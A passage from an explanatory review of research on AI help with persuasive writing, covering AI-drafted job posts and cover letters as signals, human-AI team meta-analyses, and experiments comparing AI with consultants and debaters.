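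This is stronger evidence for the second view than the petition study, but it is less directly about persuasion. A job post is meant to get jobseekers to apply, and the average post drew slightly more applications with the offer (17.3) than without it (16.4). With the offer, employers outside the main English-speaking countries got about 12% more applications per post, while those inside them saw no significant change. The posts with and without the offer came from somewhat different employers, so the text may not explain the whole difference. Still, the additional applications fit the first view better than the second, although the benefit disappeared between application and hire.

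### Why more posts brought no more hires

Wiles and Horton give two reasons. The first is that the tool encouraged posts from employers who cared less about filling the job. Without the offer of the tool, writing a post took about eight minutes on average, long enough to deter someone with only a passing interest. With the offer, it took four and a half. Employers offered the tool also contacted fewer applicants, 1.35 per post instead of 1.60. Wiles told MIT Sloan that some employers "simply wanted a way to get a sense of the applicant pool".

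The second reason is that the tool replaced effort some employers would have put into describing the job. MIT Sloan gives the example of a post that might have asked for a programmer with at least four years' experience who knows Python and Julia, whereas the AI would ask for something like an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering. Wiles and Horton measured how closely each post resembled all the others. Offering employers the tool made the average post more typical, by about a tenth of the distance between the least and most typical posts.

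Vague posts don't necessarily attract worse workers. The site recommends some applicants to employers based on their wages, ratings and work history, and the share of recommended applicants was slightly higher for employers offered AI help. Wiles and Horton attribute the problem to poor fit, as when a good programmer who doesn't know Julia applies for a job that requires it.

Their model shows how this could work. An employer can hire only if at least one applicant has the right skills. If each of N applicants has a chance p of being suitable, the chance of finding at least one is:

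1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose five people apply for a job, and each has a 20% chance of being suitable if the employer writes a careful job post, 5% if the employer writes a careless one and 10% if the AI writes it. The chance of finding at least one suitable applicant is then 67% with the careful post, 23% with the careless one and 41% with the AI's. The tool therefore helps an employer who would have been careless but gives a careful one a worse result, though the careful employer may still use it to save time.

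In the model, employers take care only over jobs that are valuable enough to justify the effort. A tool that makes careless posts less vague raises that threshold, so some employers who used to take care stop doing so. Total hiring can rise or fall, depending on how many employers stop taking care and how many were already careless. The model is therefore compatible with the result but doesn't predict it, because gains and losses would have had to cancel almost exactly. If the additional posts came mostly from people with no real intention of hiring, the result doesn't require that coincidence. The experiment can't show how much each reason contributed, because nobody can tell which employers would have posted without the tool.

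In the 2025 version of the research, each post was 15% less likely to lead to a hire, which also cancelled out the 19% rise in posting. Wiles and Horton estimate that jobseekers lost six times as much per post as employers saved in writing time, because they spent time applying for jobs that employers were less serious about filling.

Jobseekers could previously judge from a post how serious the employer was. Without AI, employers who spent more time on a post usually wrote a longer one and attracted more applicants. With AI, drafts were all about the same length, and the posts employers spent the least time on attracted more applicants.

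## The view that the advantage fades once everyone has it

When AI began drafting job posts, jobseekers lost a way of telling which employers were serious. People who hold this view expect much persuasive writing to become less informative in the same way, because a careful letter no longer sets its writer apart once anyone can produce one in seconds.

The evidence comes mainly from job applications and pitches to investors, where the reader is judging the writer as well as the request. The argument probably applies less to a complaint about a bank charge, because the bank mostly needs to know what happened.

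### Why a careful letter persuades

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies the economist Michael Spence's 1973 argument about education to job applications. Tailoring a letter to a particular job takes time and thought. In the paper's model, this is easier for able applicants, so they do more of it. An employer who favours tailored letters will then tend to hire abler people, even if nothing in the letters is useful in itself. Tailoring is a signal, a feature of the text from which readers infer something they can't see.

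Some invented numbers show how AI could weaken it. Suppose that 30 of 100 applicants are strong. Before AI, 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones send a tailored letter. The employer receives 24 tailored letters from strong applicants and 14 from weak ones, so the chance that a tailored letter comes from a strong applicant is:

24 / (24 + 14) = 63%

AI then makes tailoring easy, and the shares rise to 90% and 80%. Now 27 tailored letters come from strong applicants and 56 from weak ones:

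27 / (27 + 56) = 33%

| Chance that the applicant is strong | Tailored letter | Generic letter |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 63% | 10% |
| After AI | 33% | 18% |

Once everyone has AI, an employer learns little from a tailored letter, because it puts an applicant's chance at 33%, compared with 30% if the employer ignored the letters. A weak applicant who gets AI before anyone else moves from the 10% group to the 63% group. Once everyone has it, strong applicants who had always tailored their letters drop from 63% to 33%, although their letters are as good as ever.

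The example assumes that the employer knows how common AI help has become. An employer who is slow to notice will keep trusting tailored letters and hire more weak applicants than before.

This view also assumes that a letter persuades only because it took effort. A letter can also persuade by giving useful facts, which remain useful when other applicants provide their own. The paper on the résumé experiment explains its rise in hiring this way. How far the advantage fades therefore depends on how much of a letter's effect comes from effort and how much from information.

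### One-click letters on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a brief letter. In April 2023 the site introduced the AI Bid Writer, which reads the job post and the worker's profile and writes the letter in one click. Workers could edit the letter before sending it, and employers couldn't see who had used the tool. Only workers who paid at least $8.95 a month, the price of the Plus plan, had access.

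In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many words a cover letter shared with the job post, giving more weight to distinctive words. This measure is crude, since an applicant can repeat the post without any thought. Even so, before the launch, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher was 17% more likely to win the job.

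In a difference-in-differences comparison of 3,853 workers who had access to the tool with 14,395 who didn't, access raised the tailoring of letters by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers whose letters had been more generic gained more, which narrowed the gap between applicants, as the signalling argument requires.

The effect on callbacks, meaning private chats that employers started with applicants, is much less certain. Access raised the callback rate by an estimated 0.38 percentage points, or 5.2% of the earlier rate, but the result does not hold if the trends for workers with and without access would have differed by a plausible amount anyway. Cui and colleagues call it suggestive. Workers with access had been sending about 19 applications per active week and those without it about two, so the groups may well have been following different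 trends. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the tool appeared.

The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. It implies that using the tool raised workers' callback rate by 3.2 percentage points. But based on the relationship between tailoring and callbacks before the launch, the extra tailoring should have raised it by only about 0.65 points. Either the tool improved letters in ways that counting shared words can't detect, or the estimate is too high.

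The evidence that tailoring became a weaker signal is stronger. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The change came within a month and lasted. It was larger among employers who had recently hired on the site (51%) than among those who had not (29%), perhaps because the first group knew what applications used to look like.

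The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for those written without it. The 36% drop suggests that employers came to trust all tailored letters less, including those that people had written themselves. But some of the workers who didn't use the tool were presumably using ChatGPT. The study also only compares before and after, so it can't separate the tool's effect from that of the general spread of AI.

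Employers seem to have turned to work history instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews, grew 22% stronger. This favours established workers over newcomers, who have no history to show. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a theoretical paper about academic publishing, reaches a similar result. In its model, readers check a shrinking share of papers as writing becomes easier, and eventually use a paper only if its author's reputation is high enough.

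Cui and colleagues found no change in pay or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work. They suggest that work history made up for the weaker letters. A simpler possibility is that tailoring always mattered too little for its loss to show up in the totals, since even before the launch it accounted for only about 0.03% of the variation in who got a callback.

Most users barely edited the tool's drafts, and over three-quarters of the AI-written letters were sent within a minute of the worker requesting a draft. When a worker spent about three minutes longer than their usual time on a draft, their chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average chance was 0.44%. The extra time may not have caused the difference, because workers may spend longer on applications for jobs that suit them.

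The callback data support that explanation. The same additional editing time was associated with only 0.64 points more callbacks. At the usual rate of about one offer for every 14 callbacks, that would add only about 0.05 points to offers. Most of the difference in offers therefore seems to arise after the employer has read the letter, when a good match between worker and job would show.

### What employers paid for tailoring

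Galdin and Silbert used data from the same site over a longer period, January 2021 to July 2024. Their sample covers 61,000 coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, and 2.7 million applications. They had a language model grade the letters on nine questions. Five, which counted double, were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had understood the goal of the task. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. A letter almost identical to another by the same worker got no marks for tailoring.

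This measure is closer to what an employer would notice than shared words are. Before ChatGPT, the average letter scored 5.2 out of 18. By spring 2024, letters written with the site's tool averaged 11.9.

To put a value on a better letter, Galdin and Silbert calculated how far a worker would have to cut their price to improve their chance of being hired by the same amount. They did the same for reputation:

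| Equivalent price cut | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation higher letter score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| One standard deviation higher reputation score | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Tailoring thus lost over 40% of its value to employers while reputation gained about 65%, which agrees with the shift Cui and colleagues found. The letters' scores were more spread out than before, so employers could still tell a tailored letter from a generic one but had less reason to care about the difference.

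The data also suggest why tailoring had mattered. Before ChatGPT, employers favoured letters that scored well on the five tailoring questions, but general qualities such as good English made no clear difference. When the same worker spent longer on an application, the letter scored higher. Workers with higher-scoring letters were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star review, in large part because they had spent more time on the application. These findings fit the idea that employers were paying for a sign of effort.

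By 2024, the letter score no longer predicted who would finish the job well. Among letters written with the site's tool, those that took longer to write scored lower, perhaps because workers were replacing sentences that the tool had closely matched to the job post. The data on finished jobs cover only hired workers, and the later period had only 1,659 hires. But the estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one.

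A similar reversal has appeared in research papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that complex language went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for those written with AI help. Researchers chose whether to use AI, so part of the reversal may come from differences between those who used it and those who didn't. Either way, complex language has become a poor guide to a paper's quality.

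### A simulated market without the signal

The figures from the site can't show whether employers ended up hiring less able people, because nobody observes ability directly and AI was changing coding work itself at the same time. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information and nothing else changed.

In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to need higher pay to make a job worthwhile, so they won fewer jobs when employers could compare little besides prices. The average winning price fell by 5%, from about $108 to $103, and employers filled 1.5% fewer jobs. Employers were slightly better off overall because the lower prices more than made up for hiring less able workers. Workers' total benefit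 fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent any time on writing.

These results probably overstate the harm from AI so far. The simulation removes the signal completely, but on the real site tailoring kept more than half of its dollar value. Employers in the simulation also have no new way to judge applicants. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin told Tuck School of Business that employers could use live tests, or hire someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest.

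Employers in the model can still see a worker's reputation, but it is a poor substitute for the letter. Together with the worker's country and how quickly they applied, it explains only about 3% of the differences in ability. This figure depends on the model's measure of ability, which is estimated from the effort workers put into their letters and the prices they asked. That measure would miss any skill that shows in a work history but not in a letter.

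The real winning price also fell by about 5% between the two periods, from $113 to $108. But the average number of applications per job meanwhile rose from 29 to 63, which could have lowered prices without any loss of information. Cui and colleagues found no change in pay in the months just after the AI Bid Writer appeared.

### Can readers still spot the experts?

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, ran experiments in which they knew who the experts were. In 2023 they recruited 343 writers, each with experience in only one of two fields. The job applicants knew either data science or management consulting, and the entrepreneurs knew either retail or education. Everyone wrote a pitch for each field alone and could then use ChatGPT to improve it.

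The readers were 801 people with experience of hiring or investing. Each read eight pitches, knowing which ones ChatGPT had helped with, and estimated the chance that the writer had worked in the field. They rated the ChatGPT versions 4–6% higher for quality, though some of that gain may have come from writing a second draft. But they put the average chance that a writer had worked in the field at 45% with or without ChatGPT, when about half of the writers had.

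Cowgill and colleagues report that readers became worse at telling the experts from the rest, with screening accuracy falling by 4–9%, depending on the measure. They were also willing to pay 6–9% more for other evidence, such as a background check on an applicant or market research on a business idea.

The loss of accuracy looks smaller when measured by the average squared error, which rose only from 0.304 to 0.307. The 4% figure reflects how unsure readers were, and the 9% figure gives great weight to guesses that were almost exactly right. Readers were more hesitant with ChatGPT. They were confidently right in 19% of judgements, against 22% without it, and confidently wrong in 16%, against 17%.

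The readers had little accuracy to lose. A reader who answered 50% every time would have had an average squared error of 0.25, which is lower than the actual readers' error with or without ChatGPT. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much employers lose when letters do help them choose.

#### When AI makes experts easier to spot

The effect can also go the other way. In the model by Cowgill and colleagues, the quality of a pitch is a sum:

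quality = effort + expertise + AI boost + chance

Readers can't tell how much of a pitch's persuasiveness comes from the writer's expertise and how much from AI. If AI gives everyone the same boost, the gap between experts and non-experts stays the same, and readers who know about the boost can allow for it. In practice, AI helps some people more than others. If those differences are unrelated to expertise, they make the pitch a less reliable guide to who is an expert. If non-experts gain somewhat more, the gap also shrinks. Readers' judgments of expertise become more accurate only if experts gain so much more that the wider gap outweighs the added unpredictability.

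The model gives the share of the variation in expertise that a pitch reveals:

share revealed = (V + C)² / (V × T)

V is the variance of expertise, C is the covariance between expertise and the AI boost (positive if experts gain more), and T is the variance of pitch quality. In an example, Cowgill and colleagues set the variances of expertise and chance to 1 and that of the AI boost to 2. Without AI, pitch quality explains half of the variation in expertise (1 / 2). With AI, it explains only a quarter (1 / 4) if the boost is unrelated to expertise. To get back to half, the correlation between expertise and the boost has to reach about 0.44, so it isn't enough for AI to help experts only a little more than others.

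In theory, accuracy could also improve if AI helped non-experts so much that their pitches became better than the experts', because a very good pitch would then be a sign of a novice. Cowgill and colleagues think this is unlikely.

Across all the writers in the experiment, ChatGPT helped non-experts slightly more than experts (a covariance of −0.012, p = 0.07), but the pattern differed by country. Among writers from English-speaking countries, non-experts gained more (−0.034), and readers' errors rose by about 19% on the measure that gives most weight to near-perfect guesses. Among writers from other countries, such as Mexico, Poland and South Korea, experts gained more (+0.056), and errors fell by about 16%.

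One possible reason is that fluent English speakers can keep questioning ChatGPT until a pitch in an unfamiliar field sounds convincing, while less fluent speakers may manage this only in fields whose English vocabulary they already know. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant for readers' errors but not for their uncertainty. The model's prediction that pitch quality would rise more where experts gained more also failed, because quality rose less among writers from non-English-speaking countries. The finding is a good reason not to assume that AI always hides expertise, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

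### What an individual writer still gains

A signal can lose much of its value to readers while AI help remains worthwhile for each writer. In the worked example, the figure for a tailored letter fell from 63% to 33%, but the figure for a generic letter is now 18%. Tailoring therefore still adds 15 percentage points, down from 53. Because tailoring with AI takes almost no effort, even this smaller gain is worthwhile.

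Applicants as a group gain nothing from this, because the average chance that an employer assigns to them is 30% both before and after. Any gain for weak applicants is matched by a loss for strong ones. A study that compares users with non-users can therefore find a benefit even when applicants overall do no better than they did before AI.

The data from Freelancer.com fit this picture but don't prove it. Galdin and Silbert found that by 2024, letters written with the site's tool had about 27% higher odds of winning the job than other letters with the same score from workers with similar prices and reputations. Only paying members could use the tool, and they may have differed in other ways that employers liked. Still, the result gives no sign that employers penalized workers for using AI. The callback estimate by Cui and colleagues points in the same direction, though it is uncertain.

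An increase in applications can also reduce what a writer gains in practice. In Galdin and Silbert's sample, the chance that any one application would succeed fell by 55% after ChatGPT's release, mostly because more applications were competing for each job. A letter that raises the odds by 27% doesn't make up for that, so a worker could be right to use AI and still have a worse chance of being hired than before ChatGPT's release.

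Writers can't avoid this by refusing to use AI. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who choose how far to adopt an AI's style, which makes them easier to read but less distinctive. In the model, each writer does best by adopting more of the style than is good for the group, and those who hold out still lose because they have less variety to stand out against. Similarly, a strong applicant in the worked example who writes the tailored letter without AI spends longer on it, but the employer can't tell and still puts the chance at 33%.

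## The view that a person with AI does worse than AI alone

People who hold this view accept that a model helps most people write more persuasively. But they argue that where the model is the better persuader, its own draft would be more persuasive still, because each change a person makes risks replacing a stronger sentence with a weaker one. A charity that pays staff to edit AI-written appeals could therefore raise less than if it had sent them unedited.

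Most of the support for this view comes from reviews that pool experiments on many kinds of tasks, few of which involve persuasion. Some experiments have compared AI and human persuaders directly, but they seldom include text that a person and an AI wrote together.

### Results across many kinds of task

Vaccaro and colleagues, who distinguished augmentation from synergy, also produced the first large synthesis of experiments on both. They pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

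On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The shortfall came from decision tasks, in which participants choose between fixed options or give a number (g = −0.27). For creation tasks, in which participants produce something open-ended such as a text or a picture, the same comparison gave g = +0.19, but this estimate rests on only 34 effects and isn't distinguishable from zero (−0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

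Negative synergy doesn't by itself mean that the pair did worse than the AI, because in a third of the cases the person was the better partner. Vaccaro and colleagues also compared the pair with AI alone:

| The pair compared with | All tasks | Decision tasks | Creation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.65 | +0.52 |
| The AI alone | +0.30 | +0.22 | +1.07 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.27 | +0.19 |

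Taken literally, the fourth view is wrong on these averages. Across all tasks, the pair did slightly better than AI alone, though the confidence interval (−0.03 to 0.62) just includes zero. In creation tasks, the pair did much better. The view holds only where AI alone did better than the person alone, and there the pair scored 0.53 lower than AI alone.

The large gain over AI in creation tasks probably had more to do with the weakness of the AI of the time than with the skill of the people. In one of the pooled experiments, participants edited AI-written summaries of online posts. Editing raised the summaries' score from 4.7 to 5.5 out of 7, but summaries that people wrote alone scored 5.8. Current models write much better summaries, which leaves an editor less to add.

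### Which partner is stronger

Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from one study to show why the stronger partner matters so much. In both tasks, participants used the same interface and the AI was right 73% of the time.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The numbers fit this well. The hotel result is what would happen if participants overruled the AI in 22% of cases, picked at random, and were right as often in those cases as they were alone:

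0.78 × 73% + 0.22 × 55% = 69%

If people overruled the AI at random, the combined score would always fall between their own score and the AI's. The 90% for birds is higher than both, so the participants must have had some idea of which answers the AI was getting wrong.

A writer working from a model's draft faces a similar choice at every sentence. The resident in the library example may never have persuaded a councillor of anything, and could easily cut the paragraph that would have worked. Someone who has run ten campaigns has a better idea of what to keep. The comparison isn't exact, because a person checking hotel reviews can only accept or reject an answer, while a writer can also add something the model didn't know.

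The overall average of −0.23 also depends on which tasks researchers chose. Synergy was −0.54 where the AI alone did better than the person alone, and +0.46 where the person did better. The AI did better in 249 of the 370 cases, and weighting the two figures by those shares gives −0.21, close to the actual average. As models improve, more tasks will move into the group with negative synergy, even if people get no worse at working with AI.

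### Newer studies of generative AI

The 2024 synthesis mostly covered older AI that classifies or predicts. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the synthesis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61).

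Only 171 of those effects, from 54 experiments, also have a result for AI alone. Among them, synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The agents may have made mistakes, but an audit by a model from a different company found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers.

Part of the shortfall is an artefact of comparing the pair with whichever partner scored better. Even if the person, the AI and the pair were all equally good, chance would make either the person or the AI score higher in any one experiment, and the pair would be compared with that higher score. With 50 results in each group, this alone would produce an average synergy of about −0.08. That is far too little to explain −0.35, but it matters more where the true differences are small.

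The earlier advantage for creation tasks has not clearly reappeared. In their written results, Vaccaro and colleagues link synergy to how people and AI divided the work, and they mention creation tasks only when comparing people alone with AI alone. AI clearly beat people at decision tasks but performed about as well as they did at creation tasks. The 2024 pattern would put creation tasks near the point where pairing a person with AI could lead to a gain or a loss.

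Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. A resident who lists what happens at the library and has the model write the prose is dividing the work in roughly this way. But the researchers did not randomly assign tasks to be divided or shared, so the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test in new experiments.

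*Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a reanalysis which suggests that the verdict on human–AI teams was too pessimistic. If people need practice to work well with AI, a single laboratory session will understate what they can do. Practice may help less with persuasive writing, because a letter writer rarely finds out whether a different wording would have worked.

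### What the averages can't show about persuasion

The pooled effects combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, so an average of −0.35 can't be converted directly into points of attitude change or numbers of signatures. Little of the evidence concerns persuasive writing. Vaccaro and colleagues took their first papers from reviews covering fields such as education, programming and medicine. They also excluded preprints and working papers, where much of the recent research on persuasion appears.

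The estimate for augmentation may be too high as well, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. One statistical check for missing studies found none, but Vaccaro and colleagues don't consider that conclusive.

For writing, the damage editing can do is also limited, because a draft sent unchanged is exactly what the model wrote. The writers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues made changes only 23% of the time, so even if each edit had reduced attitude change by 2 points, the average loss would have been less than half a point. It is also unclear whether edits usually make a text less persuasive. On Freelancer.com, workers who spent longer on an AI-written letter got more job offers, though perhaps for other reasons.

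### Choosing among AI-written messages

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments on attitude change that can test the fourth view directly. In late 2022, Americans read messages of about 200 words in favour of a ban on smoking in public places or a ban on assault weapons. Members of the public wrote some of the messages, and GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote others. A third group of messages combined human and AI work, with a person reading five AI-written messages and picking the one they thought most persuasive.

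In the smoking experiment, the human writers got the same instructions as the model and could win $100 for the most persuasive message. The table shows how many more points each kind of message moved readers on a 0–100 scale than a text on an unrelated subject did.

| Message | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 3.36 | 2.35 |
| Written by AI | 3.62 | 1.81 |
| Written by AI, chosen by a person | 5.04 | 2.35 |

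Across both experiments, the chosen messages moved readers 0.94 points further than AI messages that nobody had selected (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 1.88). This gain was just short of statistical significance. The chosen messages did not differ significantly from human-written ones (+0.56, −0.94 to 2.06). If anything, the human contribution helped, contrary to the fourth view.

The 0.94-point gain may be overstated. If the AI messages' true effects had a standard deviation of 1 point, someone who always picked the best of five would gain 1.16 points on average, so a gain of 0.94 would require almost perfect judgement. Bai and colleagues cite research showing that ordinary people are poor at predicting which political appeals will work. Either the messages' effects varied more than assumed here, or part of the gain was luck.

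Choosing is also safer than editing, because a person who picks at random will on average do as well as the AI, while an editor with no judgement can make the text worse. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who rewrite a draft. It also comes from a time when the model wrote no more persuasively than the public, whereas the fourth view is about cases where the model is clearly better.

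Readers thought that whoever wrote the AI messages was better informed and more logical, and that whoever wrote the human messages was more inclined to tell stories. Bai and colleagues found signs that both impressions were connected to persuasion. A message that combined a model's facts with a writer's own story might therefore persuade better than either alone, but nobody in these experiments wrote one.

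### GPT-4 against political consultants

By late 2023, AI could write short texts about as persuasively as professionals. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, asked eight American political consultants and GPT-4 to argue for and against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that American elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4's target length was 187 words, the average for the consultants' messages. The study had 4,955 readers.

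GPT-4's plain messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for a statement and by 2.4 points when arguing against one. The whole advantage came from right-leaning messages. GPT-4 led by 4.1 points in arguing that elections are rigged, 3.4 points in arguing for deportation and 6.3 points in arguing against vaccine mandates. For left-leaning messages on the same three questions, no gap was larger than 1.5 points, and none was statistically significant.

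All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have been worse at arguing for positions they rejected. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, but length is a weak measure of effort. They also wrote only three messages for each side of each question, so one poor draft could have noticeably shifted a result.

People who write a petition or a complaint usually believe what they are writing, so the results for the left-leaning messages are more relevant to them. On those messages, the consultants and GPT-4 were about equally persuasive. Consultants also normally work in teams and take weeks over a campaign, so they may not have done their best work in the experiment.

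It is harder to say whether AI has since pulled ahead in short texts. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) predicted that larger models would make a fixed message only slightly more persuasive, because most of their advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic, which smaller models could not always do. That prediction was about model size, and later models have also improved in other ways. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI-assisted paragraphs, mostly worded by models from 2025, were more persuasive than those people wrote themselves, but the people were not professionals.

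### AI against debaters in conversation

The largest gap between AI and skilled people appears in live conversation. For their 2026 comparison of AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy questions, spent about eight paid hours researching them and earned more for doing well against the AI. They then tried to persuade members of the British public in text chats that typically lasted 14 minutes.

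AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1) and 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated results for 275 individual persuaders and found nobody who reliably matched the AI. When they surveyed the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

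#### Coaching

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with an AI tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read the instructions it had used. They could also reread their earlier chats, see how much each one had changed the other person's view, and ask what the AI would have written at any point.

The debaters wrote 19% longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims per conversation. But they were only 1.0 point more persuasive than before, which was not statistically significant (−0.5 to 2.5), and AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

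The coaching took place before the chats, and Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send AI-written text during them. The study therefore didn't test writing with AI. The result shows that a day of practice did little to help skilled people catch up with the AI, but it doesn't show whether a debater with a model's draft on the screen would do worse than the model alone.

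#### Length and speed

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the AI with limits on its speed and length. Normally it replied almost at once with about 294 words. The restricted version waited about a minute and a half and wrote about 55 words, much as the debaters did. It no longer had a lead over the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The researchers think the amount of information explains the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their views. This is a correlation between groups that differed in many other ways, but it is consistent with the effect of restricting the AI.

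The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, however. The increase of 54%, or about 1.6 claims, took the debaters from roughly three claims per conversation to between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. It also had longer conversations, averaging 6.4 exchanges compared with 4.7, and so wrote about a quarter more words in total. The debaters seem to have been more persuasive per claim than the AI.

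Perhaps they chose better claims or explained them better. Either skill would help someone editing a model's draft, which already supplies enough claims.

### From a conversation to a fixed text

The AI's speed should matter little in a letter, because a resident can spend a whole evening on a page and the councillor who reads it won't know or care how long it took. In the chats, the debaters had to write each reply while someone waited, and they couldn't paste in an argument prepared earlier.

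Writing more helps only if people keep reading. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation (294 words per reply over about six and a half exchanges), ten times the length of a message in the consultant experiment, and its readers were paid to take part. A bank employee working through a pile of complaints, or someone scrolling past a petition, will probably stop much sooner, and a model that has to make its case in 200 words loses much of its advantage.

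The restricted AI is therefore the better guide to how AI would do at writing a letter. It tied with highly skilled people, just as GPT-4 tied with consultants who were arguing for their own side, but most letter writers are not highly skilled. The coached debaters, and so the restricted AI that tied with them, moved people about 9.7 points, while randomly chosen members of the public moved them 4.7. The two figures come from different stages of the research, and the public may have written shorter messages, but the gap is large enough to allow for both differences. A current model is probably more persuasive than an ordinary writer, even at the length of a letter. In the 2024 synthesis, pairs did worse than AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, which is also when help most improved people's own performance.

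A letter writer can't answer objections as they arise, but this may make the letter only a little less persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that AI messages that drew people into an exchange were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. If the AI's advantage in conversation comes mainly from the information it provides, a page of well-chosen information can keep some of that advantage.

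Human writers can have another advantage outside the laboratory. The persuaders in the study were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A neighbour who writes a petition already has that advantage, provided the petition still sounds like them.

False claims are also riskier for a letter writer than for the AI in these chats. In the chats, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were wrong. But a bank can check a complaint against its records, and the person who signed it has to answer for any mistakes. A writer can therefore be right to delete a striking but invented figure, even if it would have made the text more persuasive to a stranger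 in an experiment.

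## Writing that depends on what only the writer knows

An apology may work because it names what the writer did wrong, and a job application because it explains why this person wants this job. A model can't include these details unless someone supplies them. Sceptics think this is where AI help fails, and Corpus and colleagues gave missing local knowledge as one possible reason why Change.org's tool didn't increase signatures. Supporters reply that the writer could have typed in the details. People should write the personal parts themselves if models handle such material badly, but give models more of it if they only lack the material.

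### Cover letters at two Dutch universities

The most direct evidence comes from job applications. *Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues) reports a spring 2024 experiment with 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities who were finishing a degree and looking for work. Each student chose one of four companies (Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo) and had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at that company. The best three letters won €500, €300 and €200, and recruiters could ask to meet strong applicants.

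The researchers randomly gave some of the students access to ChatGPT, after a ten-minute lesson in how to instruct it. The others had a ten-minute lesson on using LinkedIn and could not open ChatGPT or similar sites. The two groups were similar in university, gender, degree level, grades and age. Of the students with access, 95% used it.

Two recruiters from the chosen company read each letter together with the student's CV. They didn't know ChatGPT was involved, because their manager had told them the exercise would check whether recruiters graded consistently. They marked five aspects of the letter, gave it an overall grade, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to invite the student to an interview.

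Access to ChatGPT raised the overall grade by 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.45), or about a third of a grade point. Letters written without access averaged 5.6. Weaker letters improved most, with a gain of 0.32 standard deviations at the tenth percentile.

Access to ChatGPT did not clearly raise the interview ratings. Without it, 28% of the ratings were a 4 or a 5, and access made almost no difference to the chance of a rating that high.

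### Why the interview ratings did not follow

Abbas Nejad and colleagues explain this by looking at the parts of the letter. The last column of the table shows how strongly a better mark for each part was associated with a better interview rating, after controlling for the other parts and the CV.

| Part of the letter | Gain with ChatGPT (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Link with interview rating |
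|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Experience | 0.08 | −0.14 to 0.29 | 0.40 |
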